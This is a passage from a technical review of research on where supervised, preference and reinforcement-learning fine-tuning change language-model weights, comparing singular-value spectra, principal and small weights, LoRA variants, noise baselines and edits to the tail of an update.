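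Averaging only some of the layers gives better evidence of separation. When Lin and colleagues averaged just the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the task scores rose, so some of RLHF's changes to those layers evidently helped neither. They then let the mixing ratio vary between three groups of layers. In Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4's answers from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. Lin and colleagues say the alignment tax did not disappear. The win rate is also for general instructions, so it doesn't show what happened to refusal.

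SAVeR² tries to separate safety from reasoning during training. At each step, it calculates one gradient for safety and another for reasoning, and if they conflict, it removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning. Suppose the safety update would change two weights by (3, −1) and the reasoning update would change them by (0, 1). They conflict only in the second weight, so the corrected safety update is (3, 0). This protects reasoning only approximately, because the effect of a step depends on more than its gradient.

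With this correction, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1 on a mathematics test and 33.7 on a coding test, compared with 90.6 and 32.5 without it. Two of its three safety scores were also slightly higher, and the third, which covers the safety of the model's reasoning, was 78.0 instead of 68.7. The model evidently did not need the conflicting part of the update to become safe. The mathematics and coding differences are small, but they suggest that part of the performance loss is avoidable. Because the correction compares whole gradients, these results are not evidence that the avoidable part lies in the small singular directions.

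## 2025: where supervised and reinforcement training change the weights

Staats and colleagues inferred where fine-tuning acts from the damage truncation did to a BERT model trained on BoolQ. In 2025, several groups examined this more directly by comparing a model's weights before and after training. The most detailed of these studies, *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found that supervised fine-tuning disturbed the strongest directions of the pretrained matrices, while reinforcement learning mostly left them alone. If alignment training behaves like reinforcement learning, its effects might lie outside the strongest directions, though not necessarily in the weakest ones.

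The study mainly covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers a question, such as a mathematics problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes correct answers more likely. This training doesn't involve human preferences or refusals.

### Weights that appear not to change

Zhu and colleagues first measured the share of weights that had the same stored value before and after training. It was between 0.6% and 18.8% in three models with supervised training, and between 36% and 92% in twelve models with reinforcement learning. For two base models, the two kinds of training can be compared from the same starting point.

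| Starting model | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.6% unchanged | 79.7% and 79.9% unchanged (two runs) |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 18.8% unchanged | 68.3% unchanged |

Much of this difference comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values differ by roughly 0.4% to 0.8%. Neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02 and about 0.000008 apart near 0.001. If training adds 0.00001 to a weight of each size, the smaller one moves to a new stored value and the larger one rounds back to its old value.

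When the researchers raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had seemed unchanged did change. They also cite another group that found that few weights stayed unchanged with 32-bit storage. A high share of unchanged weights therefore shows that the updates were small compared with the weights, not that training skipped those weights.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because different training runs tended to change the same weights. They compared five models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. In one block, the average ratio for each matrix was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights also formed stripes along the rows of the query, key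 and value matrices and the columns of the attention-output matrix.

The chance figure is calculated as if every weight in a matrix were equally likely to change. But rounding makes the same small weights the easiest to change in every run, so some of the agreement would appear even if the underlying updates had nothing in common.

### How far a small update can move the strongest directions

The theory in the paper has three parts. The first is a limit on how much the model's behaviour can change in one step. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model itself and makes the better ones more likely, whereas supervised training pulls the model towards answers from elsewhere, which may be far from anything it would have written. If a step changes the answer probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most K, then for small K the change to any weight matrix satisfies, approximately,

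‖ΔW‖_F ≤ √(2K/μ)

where μ measures how sensitive the probabilities are to the weights, in the least sensitive direction that the update uses. If some direction barely affects the output, μ is tiny and the bound allows a large change. The limit also applies to a single step, and training takes hundreds or thousands of them. In one run without an explicit penalty, the divergence from the original model grew steadily.

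The second part concerns where a limited update goes. It draws on two theorems. One is Weyl's inequality, by which no singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of the update, written ‖ΔW‖₂. The other, Wedin's theorem, limits the angle θ by which the space spanned by the k strongest directions can turn:

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

This form is accurate when the update is much smaller than the gap between the two singular values. A stricter version subtracts ‖ΔW‖₂ from the gap.

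For example, let W₀ = diag(10, 5, 0.1), and let the largest singular value of the update be 0.4. The gap between the second and third singular values is 4.9, so the plane of the two strongest directions can tilt by only about five degrees. If two singular values are closer together than the size of the update, Wedin's theorem doesn't limit how far the directions on either side of the gap can turn. The directions lower in the spectrum turn easily because their singular values are crowded together.

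Both theorems depend only on the size of the update, so they hold for a random update as well as for one along the strongest direction. They therefore can't show that reinforcement learning avoids that direction. Zhu and colleagues propose that it does, because a pretrained model should be most sensitive to changes along its principal directions. A limit on behavioural change would then let the weights move further in other directions. Measuring that sensitivity directly would have taken too much computation, so they tested the idea indirectly. The third part of the theory is the rounding described above, which hides the smallest changes.

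The measured spectra fit the theory. In three models, reinforcement learning left the largest singular values nearly unchanged and rotated their directions only slightly, while supervised training changed both more. The most useful comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, one trained with each method, that had similar mathematics scores. But similar scores don't mean the updates were the same size, and a larger supervised update would change the largest singular values and their directions more, whatever direction the update took. Here too, the proper comparison is with a random update of the same size.

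### Principal weights and low-magnitude weights

Zhu and colleagues then looked at individual weights. They truncated each pretrained matrix to its strongest directions and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. They called the smallest entries of the original matrix low-magnitude weights. Reinforcement learning changed fewer principal weights and more low-magnitude weights than expected by chance. Some weights were in both groups because they were small in the original matrix but relatively large after truncation. Excluding these weights reduced the overlap between changed weights and principal weights much further.

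Rounding could also produce much of this pattern. Principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes. So updates of the same size everywhere would appear to avoid the principal weights and favour the small ones. Zhu and colleagues accept this explanation for the low-magnitude weights but treat the avoidance of principal weights as real. They could have separated real avoidance from the effect of rounding by comparing principal weights with other weights of the same size, or by examining the updates before rounding.

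They also tried to show that the pretrained geometry causes the pattern. In two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, they applied matching rotations to the value and output matrices. The rotations cancel out, so the model computes the same function as before. In one of these layers, they also shuffled the attention heads. In the altered layers, the weights that training changed matched those changed in an ordinary run no better than chance, while the match in untouched layers remained high.

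This experiment shows that the pattern depends on how the weights are laid out, but it can't identify which directions training tends to update. A rotation leaves every singular value unchanged and only changes how the same directions appear as entries. For example, rotating the inputs of diag(10, 1) by 45 degrees changes the rows to (7.07, 7.07) and (−0.71, 0.71), but the singular values are still 10 and 1. An update of 0.1 to the weaker direction changes one entry before the rotation and two entries, by about 0.07 each, after it. The changed entries would therefore stop matching even if training updated exactly the same singular directions as before.

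### Training only some of the weights

A stronger test is to freeze part of the model and see whether training still works. The group did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, choosing which weights to train before training began. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
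| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Low-magnitude only | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the non-principal half scored about 1.5 points higher than training the principal half. Training the combined non-principal and low-magnitude set nearly matched full training after 500 steps, and the model's answers moved away from the original at almost the same rate as in full training. The random set, which controls for the effect of simply training three-quarters of the weights, trailed the chosen set by 0.9 points after 320 steps and 1.5 after 500. The choice of weights seems to matter a little, but three of the four tests have only 30 or 40 questions each.

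These results do not show that reinforcement learning works through the smallest singular directions. The low-magnitude set contains 59% of the weights, so it includes many of ordinary size. Small weights also don't correspond to small singular directions, because changing one weight usually affects both strong and weak directions.

An update "off the principal directions" is not necessarily in the weakest directions. Suppose a matrix has 1,500 singular directions and the strongest 100 count as principal. Of the other 1,400, only 150 are in the weakest tenth. An update could lie almost entirely in the remaining 1,250, and truncating the weakest tenth would then barely affect it.

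### Models trained on preferences

The evidence most relevant to alignment comes from two models that other researchers had trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one with DPO and the other with SimPO, a related method. In both, the singular values stayed almost the same and the strongest directions rotated only slightly. Again, the weights that changed tended not to be the principal ones.

These models suggest that the pattern extends beyond mathematics to preference training. But their training was mainly for instruction following, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure refusal or any other safety behaviour. The starting model was already an instruct model that Meta had trained for helpfulness and safety, so the comparison covers a late round of preference training, not the update that first taught the model to refuse. Studying that update would require comparing a base model with its safety-trained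 version.

SimPO also fits poorly with the first part of the theory because, unlike DPO, it has no reference model to keep the new model near the old one. If the strongest directions remain stable without a reference model, a low learning rate and a short training run may be enough to explain this.

### Supervised training and the top of the spectrum

Some evidence suggests that supervised training mainly affects the directions with the largest singular values, not the smallest, as Staats and colleagues proposed. In *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions. The largest singular values grew, while the rest hardly changed. The strongest singular vectors ended up nearly at right angles to the pretrained vectors of the same rank, while the weaker ones stayed closely aligned with theirs.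 They concluded that fine-tuning puts new knowledge into a few dominant directions.

Comparing singular vectors by their position in the ranking can exaggerate the change, because training may reorder them. Suppose diag(10, 9.9) becomes diag(10, 10.1). The second direction is now the stronger one, so comparing first with first and second with second gives a similarity of zero in both cases, even though neither direction has moved.

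Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, avoided this problem by comparing each new singular vector with every pretrained one. They called a new vector an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every pretrained vector was below a chosen threshold. Full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder among the ten strongest directions of a matrix, either in RoBERTa or in LLaMA2-7B models trained on code or mathematics. Instead, it made small changes to the existing strong directions. This is hard to reconcile with the near-right angles that Si and colleagues report, though the models and training data differed.

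Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) did produce intruders. They appeared in LLaMA2-7B with updates of rank up to at least 256 but not at rank 2,048, where the result looked much like full fine-tuning. An intruder's singular value grew during training, moving it towards the top of the spectrum. The location a study finds for a behaviour in a LoRA-trained model may therefore depend as much on the training method as on the behaviour.

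Shuttleworth and colleagues also tested the intruders' effect by multiplying the singular value of the strongest one in each matrix by a factor between zero and one, leaving everything else unchanged. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, a factor of 0.3 lowered test accuracy by 0.1% but undid a third of the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused, as measured by how badly the model predicted ordinary text. Shrinking a neighbouring pretrained direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. The most conspicuous change to the spectrum thus caused much of the damage to old abilities but contributed little to the new skill, so the largest part of an update isn't necessarily where the learned behaviour is stored.

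Zhu and colleagues took the idea of principal weights from *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced LIFT, a supervised method that trains only the top 5% of these weights. On LLaMA-3-8B, LIFT averaged 87.9% on commonsense questions and 81.8% on arithmetic, compared with 86.6% and 80.2% for training all the weights. On one arithmetic test, it also did better than training the same number of weights chosen at random, by original size, or by gradient.

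In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues added random noise to chosen groups of weights in LLaMA-2-7B. Noise in the principal weights made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, and in a version fine-tuned for arithmetic it reduced accuracy to zero. The same noise in the other groups had little effect.

LIFT shows that supervised training can work very well when restricted to principal weights, but not that ordinary supervised training concentrates its changes there. LIFT rotated the strongest directions of the attention-output, up-projection and down-projection matrices much further than full fine-tuning did. In the query, key and gate matrices, those directions hardly moved. The effect of supervised training on the strongest directions therefore depends on the type of matrix, even within one model.

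### The case for small weights and weak directions

Two studies come closer to supporting the idea that a model's low-magnitude components are important, though they define low magnitude differently. In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) studied individual weights. When they fine-tuned BERT on a language task and a vision model on images, the largest gradients tended to fall on weights close to zero. The association was weaker when they trained the vision model from scratch.

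They measure this association by dividing the median size of the weights with the largest gradients by the maximum size among the 80% of weights with the smallest gradients. A median is far below a maximum in any large group, so this ratio can be low even without an association. In a matrix of a few million normally distributed weights, it would be about 0.13 if weights and gradients were unrelated. The smaller of their two vision models had ratios between 0.04 and 0.20, so it offers little evidence. The larger one had lower ratios, between 0.009 and 0.07, but a few unusually large weights could also cause that. The smallest 10% of weights did not include all the weights with the top 0.001% of gradients, so the smallest weights and those with the largest gradients are not the same group.

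The training results are more persuasive. Zhou and colleagues built NanoAdam, an optimiser that periodically selects the smallest weights and updates only those. When they trained BERT on a sentiment task, updating the small weights worked better than updating the same number of random weights, and updating the largest weights worked worst. The table compares NanoAdam with AdamW, a standard optimiser that updates every weight, on seven language tasks.

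| Model | AdamW, average score | NanoAdam, average score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 84.6 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 87.1 | 87.9 |

NanoAdam also reduced forgetting. When the vision model ResNet101 learned one set of images and then another, its accuracy on the first set fell by 68 points with AdamW and by less than 13 with NanoAdam.

LIFT selects weights that are large after truncation, while NanoAdam selects weights that are small before it, and both beat ordinary fine-tuning on their own tests. These criteria appear opposite, though a weight can meet both. Still, the two results suggest that a pretrained model can learn a new task through quite different parts of its weights. The success of a method that updates only some weights is therefore weak evidence about where unrestricted training stores what it learns. NanoAdam's results also concern individual weights,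 not singular directions.

Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, grouped RoBERTa's singular directions from strongest to weakest and used Fisher information to compare how pretraining and a paraphrase task depended on each group. The similarity fell steadily from the strongest group to the weakest. They concluded that a new task can reuse the strong directions but must substantially adapt the weak ones.

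This is the nearest thing to independent support for the proposal by Staats and colleagues, but it doesn't show where fine-tuning acts. Low agreement means that two tasks use the weak directions differently. It doesn't measure how much training changes those directions or the effect of removing them afterwards.

Wi and Park then designed a form of LoRA that caps the singular values of the update at a level taken from the pretrained matrix. They say this guides learning towards the weak part of the spectrum, but the cap limits only the strength of the update and does not constrain its direction.

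The cap reduced forgetting in practice. On the paraphrase task, ordinary LoRA produced an update with a largest singular value of 3.39, and RoBERTa's accuracy on text like its pretraining data fell from 61.6% to 3.8%. With the cap, the largest singular value was 0.94 and the accuracy was 32.0%, while the score on the paraphrase task rose slightly. This is good evidence that smaller updates cause less forgetting, regardless of their direction.

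### Starting an adapter at one end of the spectrum

Two variants of LoRA allow a more direct test because each starts training from one end of the singular value spectrum. PiSSA initializes the trainable part with the strongest singular directions of the pretrained matrix and freezes the rest, while MiLoRA does the same with the weakest. The frozen and trainable parts initially sum to the original matrix, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training starts.

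The evidence conflicts on whether supervised training works better in the principal or the minor directions. Liu and colleagues and Wi and Park both report results for LLaMA-2-7B on the same eight commonsense tests. Liu and colleagues found PiSSA about one point ahead of ordinary LoRA, while Wi and Park list PiSSA nearly four points behind LoRA and MiLoRA 1.6 points ahead of it. Different adapter ranks may explain some of the disagreement, but the results give no clear sign that supervised training needs the principal directions.

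Zhu and colleagues expected PiSSA to do badly under reinforcement learning, because it forces training into the directions they say reinforcement learning avoids. They found that PiSSA had no clear gain over LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates. By the same reasoning, MiLoRA should do well.

In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (December 2025), Yin, Wu and colleagues found that it did not. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics problems with more than a dozen methods and averaged the scores on six tests.

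| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.5% |
| All weights trained | 44.9% |
| LoRA | 42.5% |
| MiLoRA | 18.0% |
| PiSSA | 0.2% |

PiSSA destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. MiLoRA improved at first and then deteriorated, ending far below the untrained model. Although MiLoRA starts in the weak directions, Yin and colleagues found that its final update had a sharp spike at the strongest singular directions, much like PiSSA's.

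Yin and colleagues argue that the weakest singular values are so small that MiLoRA's adapter starts at practically zero. The gradient then determines where the update goes, and they say it points towards the principal directions. This explanation can't be complete, because ordinary LoRA starts at exactly zero and trained without collapsing. If the gradient always pointed towards the principal directions, training all the weights should have produced the same spike, and it did not. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the precise reasons for these failures are still unclear.

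The MiLoRA result conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' claim less than it first appears to, because their claim is about successful reinforcement learning and the MiLoRA run collapsed. The update ended up in the principal directions as the model collapsed, which is consistent with their view that changing those directions is dangerous. The result does count against a stronger reading of their claim, in which reinforcement learning naturally concentrates its updates in the smallest directions and keeps them there.

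The successful run that trained all the weights is harder to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' account. Yin and colleagues found that its update was spread evenly across the whole spectrum, with no sign of avoiding the strongest directions. Such an update lies mostly outside the principal directions because most directions are not principal. Only about a tenth of its squared size would fall in the weakest tenth of the directions, so truncating them would leave the other nine-tenths of the update in place.

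## 2026: comparing fine-tuning updates with noise and with training that has no alignment content

The 2025 studies compared trained weights with the pretrained directions they started from. Several researchers have also looked for signs of alignment in the singular directions of the fine-tuning update itself, ΔW. If alignment training makes a small, orderly change, ΔW might use only a few of these directions, whereas a diffuse change would use nearly all of them. In October 2026, Altaf showed that the number of directions used depends heavily on how they are counted, and that instruction training produces an update of much the same shape as training on Wikipedia.

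### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of this work responds to the superficial alignment hypothesis, from the 2023 paper *LIMA*. *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the claim that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use when it talks to people. If so, one might expect alignment to leave a small, structured trace in the weights.

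*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) restates the hypothesis in terms of how many bits of extra program a model needs to reach a given score. Post-training raised the mathematics score of SmolLM3, an open model, from 58.4% to 82.8%. It also greatly shortened the program needed for strong performance, since programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the post-trained model. The post-training data included the training questions for the tests, which could explain part of these gains.

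Even if the hypothesis is right, alignment need not be stored in any particular part of the weights, because a change that takes few bits to describe can alter every weight. Adding 0.001 to all of them is one example.

### Three measures of one spectrum

Full fine-tuning nearly always gives ΔW full rank in the strict sense, because almost none of its singular values is exactly zero. Researchers therefore use softer measures. Three of them matter here:

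- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1% as large as the largest.
- The entropy effective rank is exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, it equals k.
- The stable rank is Σσᵢ²/σ₁², the total energy of the matrix divided by the energy of its strongest direction. Energy here means the squared singular value, whatever the inputs are.

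Suppose an update has 100 directions, one with a singular value of 10 and 99 with a singular value of 1. The threshold count is 100, because every singular value is above the cutoff of 0.1. The effective rank is about 88. The stable rank is (100 + 99)/100, or about 2. All three measures are correct, though their values differ, because the update uses every direction but has about half its energy in one.

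Nor can anyone interpret these numbers without a noise baseline, because even a random matrix does not have equal singular values. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the stable rank of a large random matrix with m rows and n columns is about

mn/(√m + √n)²

which for a square matrix is only a quarter of the full rank. As a baseline for trained updates, Altaf used the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, where there has been no learning at all. The table gives each measure as a fraction of its maximum, averaged over the attention and feed-forward matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights.

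| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | Stable rank | Energy in the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instruction tuning | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Update from Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Update from Python code | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Update from scrambled text | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| Update from DPO | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.053 | 5.8% |
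| Update from DPO, half the labels swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.055 | 5.7% |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.436 | 0.6% |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.178 | 2.2% |

The instruction-tuning update has a few strong directions followed by a long tail that declines slowly and holds most of the energy. Its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, but by the threshold count the two are almost indistinguishable, which was also Altaf's first impression. "The tail of the update" can therefore mean a small part of the update or most of it, depending on the cutoff.

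### Training without alignment content

A concentrated update would be evidence about alignment only if other kinds of training did not produce one. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M separately on 10,000 instruction examples, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the word order scrambled within each article. For each model, all runs used the same optimiser settings and about the same number of training tokens.

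In Qwen, the stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and code were so close that the differences could have been zero. In SmolLM2, the data did matter, but instruction tuning (0.025) fell between Wikipedia (0.020) and code (0.034). The code runs took fewer steps because code files are long, but matching the number of steps moved code further from instruction tuning in both models. Altaf could not explain why scrambled text, which contains little to learn beyond word frequencies, gave the most concentrated update.

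The control for preference training was stricter. Starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the run with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. This kept the text identical but removed any overall preference to learn. On about 190 new pairs, the DPO model favoured the better answer 65% of the time, while the control did so 51% of the time, which is at chance. Yet the two updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank.

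Altaf also measured the overlap between the 16 strongest output directions of two updates, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0.04. The real DPO update overlapped with the control (0.27) about as much as with a second real DPO run (0.28).

Learning preferences may still leave a trace in the weights. ΔW and −ΔW have the same singular values and directions, although adding them to a model pushes it in opposite ways. Swapping the two answers in a pair roughly reverses how that pair pushes the model during training. The two runs may therefore have moved along the same directions but by different amounts or with different signs, and none of these measures would detect it. The control also shared half of its pairs with the real run.

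Training content did affect which directions an update used. In SmolLM2, the updates from two instruction-tuning runs with different seeds and samples overlapped by 0.51, while those from instruction tuning and training on Wikipedia overlapped by 0.13. A behaviour could therefore still have its own location in the weights, but counting the directions in an update does not help locate it.

The released models gave similar results. In thirteen pairs with up to 8 billion weights, the stable rank of the update was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise, and instruction-tuned models looked no different from models specialised in code or mathematics. One pair was an accidental control, because the supervised version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, did not descend from the main release of its supposed base model. The cosine similarity of their weights was 0.00. The difference between these unrelated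 models had a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 of the true update, so a rank measure can't establish even that one model was trained from the other.

### The effect of an update

A noise baseline can also be applied to what an update does. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, starts from the fact that a small change Δ to a model's weights changes its next-word probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about

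½ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher matrix. Its diagonal entries measure the importance of single weights, much like the scores that Hsu and colleagues used to compress BERT, and its other entries describe how changes to different weights combine. Shiromani divides this quantity for a real update by its average for random updates of the same size, and calls the ratio leverage. An update with a leverage of 1 changes the output no more than noise would.

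| Stage of training | Size of update relative to the weights | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Two stretches of pretraining | About 37% | 0.78 and 0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 15% | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 0.15% or less | 388 to 1,508 |
| DPO | About 0.1% or less | 378 to 22,570 |

Preference updates are thus low-magnitude in that they are tiny compared with the weights, but they change the output far more than their size suggests. The gap in leverage between stages partly reflects how far each stage moved the weights. In Shiromani's supervised and DPO runs with standard losses, leverage fell as training moved the weights further. When both methods had moved a small model's weights by about 0.1% of their size, DPO had two to four times the leverage of supervised training.

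Shiromani also kept the size and position of every individual change but gave each one a random sign. The post-training updates then had between 0.8 and 3.9 times the effect of a random update, whereas reinforcement learning and most DPO updates had hundreds or thousands of times the effect before. Nearly all the effect of those updates comes from how the individual changes combine. One can therefore learn little about what the training did from which weights changed most or whether those weights were small.

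Another test deleted a random share of the changes in an update and scaled up the rest to compensate. Deleted changes return a weight to its pretrained value, whereas ordinary pruning sets the weight to zero. If p is the share of changes kept and ρ is the ratio between the effect of the real update and that of its random-sign version, the expected damage relative to the update's own effect is

(1 − p)/(pρ)

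For the reinforcement-learning update of OLMo 2 1B, ρ was 474, so the formula predicts that keeping a tenth of the changes does damage equal to 1.9% of the update's effect. The measured damage was 2.0%. The effect on ordinary text must therefore be spread over a great many weights. Supervised updates, with a ρ of about 3, are much more fragile. The formula predicts damage nearly three times as large as the update's effect, and Shiromani found that the method had failed by that point. These tests used web, chat, mathematics and code text, so they don't show whether refusal is equally spread out.

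### An unchanged rank and a broken model

Wu and colleagues looked for evidence of the superficial alignment hypothesis in the full weight matrices W. They calculated the entropy effective rank of matrices from Llama and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, and found almost no change. One key matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 in both versions. They concluded that post-training largely preserves the singular subspaces of the weights and is therefore superficial.

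The effective rank can't support that conclusion, because it depends only on the singular values. Swapping two rows of a matrix, for example, exchanges two of its outputs but leaves every singular value unchanged.

Altaf repeated the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B, one of the same models, and confirmed that post-training changed the effective rank by only 0.13%. Adding a random update to the base model, matched in size to the real one in each matrix, changed the effective rank by about 0.5%. The table shows how the updates affected accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Each version answered in the prompt format suited to it.

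| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% |
| Base model with a random update | 4.1% and 4.8% (two draws) |
| Base model with the real update's singular values in random directions | 5.8% |
| Instruct model | 64.5% |
| Instruct model with a random update | 11.9% |

An update can ruin a model or turn it into a working assistant while hardly changing the effective rank of W. Some of the damaged models kept generating text until they reached the length limit, but this doesn't explain their low accuracy. Among the answers that finished, the randomly altered base models were right only 7% to 8% of the time, compared with 63% for the original base model.

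The version with the real singular values is the most informative because its update had exactly the same spectrum as the real one, so whatever made the real update useful was in its directions. The real update changed W's effective rank less than a random one did, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.8 across seven pairs of models, so post-training is not random in this respect. But this difference is visible only in comparison with the random update, and it doesn't show whether the change is superficial.

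### Removing the weakest part of an update

Wu and colleagues also proposed Timber, a method for editing the update. It decomposes ΔW into singular directions, keeps as many of the strongest as the effective rank indicates, and multiplies the rest by a factor λ between 0 and 1. They reasoned that moving an instruct model slightly back towards its base model would restore some of the variety in its answers. Timber raised the average score on five benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.7 points in seven models. The largest gain for Qwen3-0.6B was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, where accuracy rose from 23.7% to 28.8%.

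If the gain is real, the weakest directions of an update have some effect, even if it is unhelpful. Altaf found no sign of the gain. In Qwen3-0.6B, the cutoff leaves 17% of the directions in the tail, but they hold only 1.1% of the update's energy. On GPQA-Diamond, the edit changed accuracy by less than a point at each of three values of λ. The test was small and used different prompts and a shorter answer limit, so it could have missed a gain of one to three points, but probably not a gain of five.

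When Altaf removed this tail, accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems went from 63.4% to 63.9%, well within the margin of error. A lower cutoff, based on the stable rank, put 59% of the update's energy in the tail, and removing that lowered accuracy to 59.3%. Because this removed most of the update, the drop provides little evidence about its weakest directions.

A comparison on all 1,319 problems separates the choice of directions from the amount removed.

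| Edit to the update | Share of problems solved in one try | Share solved in at least one of eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 85.1% |
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 62.3% | 85.3% |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | 63.1% | 85.9% |
| Tail set by stable rank, halved | 62.9% | 86.9% |
| Whole update multiplied by about 0.75 | 65.8% | 87.8% |

The last two edits leave an update of the same size, but scaling the whole update did better than targeting its weakest singular directions. Scaling the whole update is the same operation as the weight averaging that Lin and colleagues used to reduce the alignment tax. Partly undoing post-training therefore helped on this test, but undoing the weakest part in particular had no advantage. Scaling the whole update did not help on GPQA-Diamond, where average accuracy fell by about three points, a loss within the margin of error.

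Altaf did not measure refusal in any of these experiments. The result for the last 1.1% of the energy makes it unlikely that much mathematical ability depends on that tail. It can't be extended to safety without a test, because a model could keep its arithmetic and lose some of its refusals.

### Shortcuts in the tail

The best evidence that removing the tail of an update can remove one behaviour and spare another comes from work on bias. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) studied shortcuts, patterns that usually predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with it. For example, a model trained to detect toxic comments may learn to react to any mention of certain groups of people because toxic comments often mention those groups.

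They fine-tuned all the weights of three instruct models on four classification tasks. For each weight matrix, they then calculated ΔW, kept only the strongest singular directions of ΔW, and added the result back to the starting weights. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they subtracted accuracy on the minority groups of examples, where the shortcut misleads, from accuracy on the majority groups. The table gives the percentage by which truncation reduced this gap, with the share of directions kept in brackets.

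| Task | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 68 (20%) | 42 (20%) | 60 (5%) |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 41 (5%) | 23 (10%) | 45 (5%) |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 42 (20%) | 34 (15%) | 44 (10%) |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 45 (5%) | 45 (5%) | 38 (5%) |

Accuracy fell by less than two points in every case. These are best cases, because Sun and Troitskii picked the share of directions that reduced the gap most within that limit. They also report reductions of up to fivefold in their abstract, but the largest in the table is 68%, or about threefold.

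Several controls support their view that the order of the directions matters. Keeping the weakest directions instead of the strongest destroyed accuracy faster than it closed the gap, and keeping random directions gave a result in between. Low-rank training with LoRA did not reduce the gap at matched accuracy, so the benefit doesn't come from low rank alone.

But these controls don't rule out a simpler explanation, that truncation works by moving the model partway back to its starting point, where the shortcut was weaker. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that this could account for some or most of the reduction. Their random control can't exclude it, because a random fifth of the directions holds only about a fifth of the energy, while the strongest fifth holds more. They did not try shrinking the whole update to the size of the truncated one, the comparison that overturned the case for Timber.

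Their tail is also much larger than Timber's. They removed the weakest 80% to 95% of the directions, and in the layers they examined, it took about the strongest three-quarters of the directions to hold 90% of the energy. Removing the weakest 80% from such a matrix must have removed at least 30% of its energy. This evidence therefore concerns a large, lower-ranked part of the update, and it doesn't conflict with Altaf's finding that the last 1.1% had no measurable effect.

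A further experiment shows that a shortcut need not be in the tail. Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review in a training set, so that a model could get every answer right from the marker alone. In the test set, the marker appeared equally often on positive and negative reviews, and fine-tuning lowered accuracy there from 88% to 51%. When they kept the strongest 20% of directions in the smaller Qwen model, the gap shrank by only about 24%, so most of the shortcut survived in the strong directions. When they kept only 5%, the gap nearly disappeared and accuracy returned to 87%. They interpret this as a case where the shortcut is all there is to learn, so it takes up the whole update.

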